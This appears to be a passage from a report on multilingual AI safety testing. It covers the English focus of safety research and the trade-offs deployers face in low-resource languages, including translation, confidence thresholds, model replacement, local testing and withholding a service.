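Safety research is mostly about English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a survey of nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese. Half of the papers that studied only English did not name the language, so readers could mistake an English result for a general one. Of 20 leading models with wide language support, only five had published reports of multilingual safety training and of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

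Accuracy tests cover more languages than safety tests do. For example, Anthropic's published safety results include no low-resource languages and cover far fewer languages overall than its accuracy results. A company that deploys an Anthropic model in Hausa would therefore have to run its own safety tests.

Governments have begun to test models in more languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and other government bodies tested two open models in ten languages, including Swahili. But Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that tests of the most advanced models seldom include the languages in which errors like the antibiotics example occur. It adds that very few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' networks, and that the institutes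 often depend on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models.

None of this amounts to a legal duty to test a model in a particular language. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. These reports could expose a failure in any language, but only after it has happened and someone has recognised it. The requirement also does little for users outside that market, such as those in Ethiopia or Myanmar. The panel reviews evidence and doesn't set rules.

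In tests by Zhang and colleagues, several commercial models were least safe in English. The panel's statement that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages than in English is therefore too general. A regulator that relied on that statement could require extra tests in Swahili and miss a model whose main weakness was in English.

For many languages, the tests don't exist yet. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* says that most low-resource languages still can't support systematic safety testing. UNDP proposes testing in stages, starting with whether a model can recognise the script and understand the text, and only later covering its reasoning, uncertainty and safeguards. This order is sensible because, as the Somali results showed, a refusal rate means little when most of a model's replies are unintelligible.

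Local groups have started to build safety tests for low-resource languages. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a public collection, released in July 2026, that covers languages such as Hausa, Yoruba and Akan. No results for any model have been published yet.

### Comparing the options

A company that finds a serious weakness can try to work around it, replace the model or decide not to offer the service. Each choice has different drawbacks and can fail in a different way.

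| Option | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Translate questions into English | An extra step, plus a human translator for risky uses | The model confidently answers a mistranslated question |
| Set a threshold for each language | A few hundred labelled answers and more human checking | Confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Use a different base model | Repeating every test | The new model may be weaker in another language or refuse less reliably |
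| Test with local speakers | Paying speakers and subject experts | A small test misses rare errors |
| Withhold the use | People lose a service they may have no substitute for | They turn to a general chatbot instead |

Whether translation helps depends on how many questions it ruins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.9% in English and 76.7% in Igbo on Global-MMLU. If the model gets every ruined question wrong and answers the rest as well as it does in English, translation raises accuracy only when it ruins less than

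$$\frac{92.9-76.7}{92.9}=17\%$$

of the questions. In Nepali, where the model scored 89.1%, the limit is 4%. Translation is therefore most attractive in languages that the model handles badly, which tend to be the ones where translation is also least reliable. Questions about local matters can lose information even when the translation is good.

A new threshold costs less than a new model, but it works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A company should therefore first measure AUROC in the language. If it is close to 50%, no threshold will help much, and the only ways to make the accepted answers more accurate are to improve the model or check every answer. A threshold on answer confidence also doesn't fix a model's failure to refuse harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues fix this by strengthening the model's internal signal of harm, but their method requires access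 to the model's activations, so customers of a closed commercial service can't apply it themselves.

Replacing the base model can have the largest effect. Du and colleagues tested two decision models from the same developer. The one built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.0 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the one built on Gemma 4 lost 3.0. The Gemma-based model had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error across the 14 languages, but it ranked only 17th on the mainly English leaderboard from which Du and colleagues chose their models, so a company that shortlisted the top five would have missed it. GLiDE-27B, which ranked second on the leaderboard, came 13th in accuracy across the 14 languages.

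Any comparison between models should use tests that people wrote or translated, because machine-translated ones can hide much of the loss.

Local testing has a limit that better questions can't remove. If a model answers *n* questions without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% level of certainty. After 300 questions about medicines with no dangerous answer, the rate could be 1%, or 100 dangerous answers in every 10,000. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions. Few organisations can pay Tigrinya-speaking doctors to check that many, so for the riskiest uses the company also needs a person to check answers after launch, and a way for users to report mistakes in their own language.

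Not deploying a model for a particular use avoids these errors but can also do harm. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, and where institutions were overstretched, models had begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists. Popken and Raman found that this increases both the benefits and the risks. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) reports that speakers of low-resource languages already face higher costs and more limited access.

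Deployers should therefore compare the service with what people would do without it. If a clinic has an interpreter, an unchecked Tigrinya translation of a prescription adds risk for little benefit. If there is no interpreter, refusing to translate may leave the patient with instructions they can't read, or with an untested free chatbot. The clinic could still limit the service to uses where mistakes are easy to notice and correct, such as booking appointments, and arrange a telephone interpreter for doses and warning signs.
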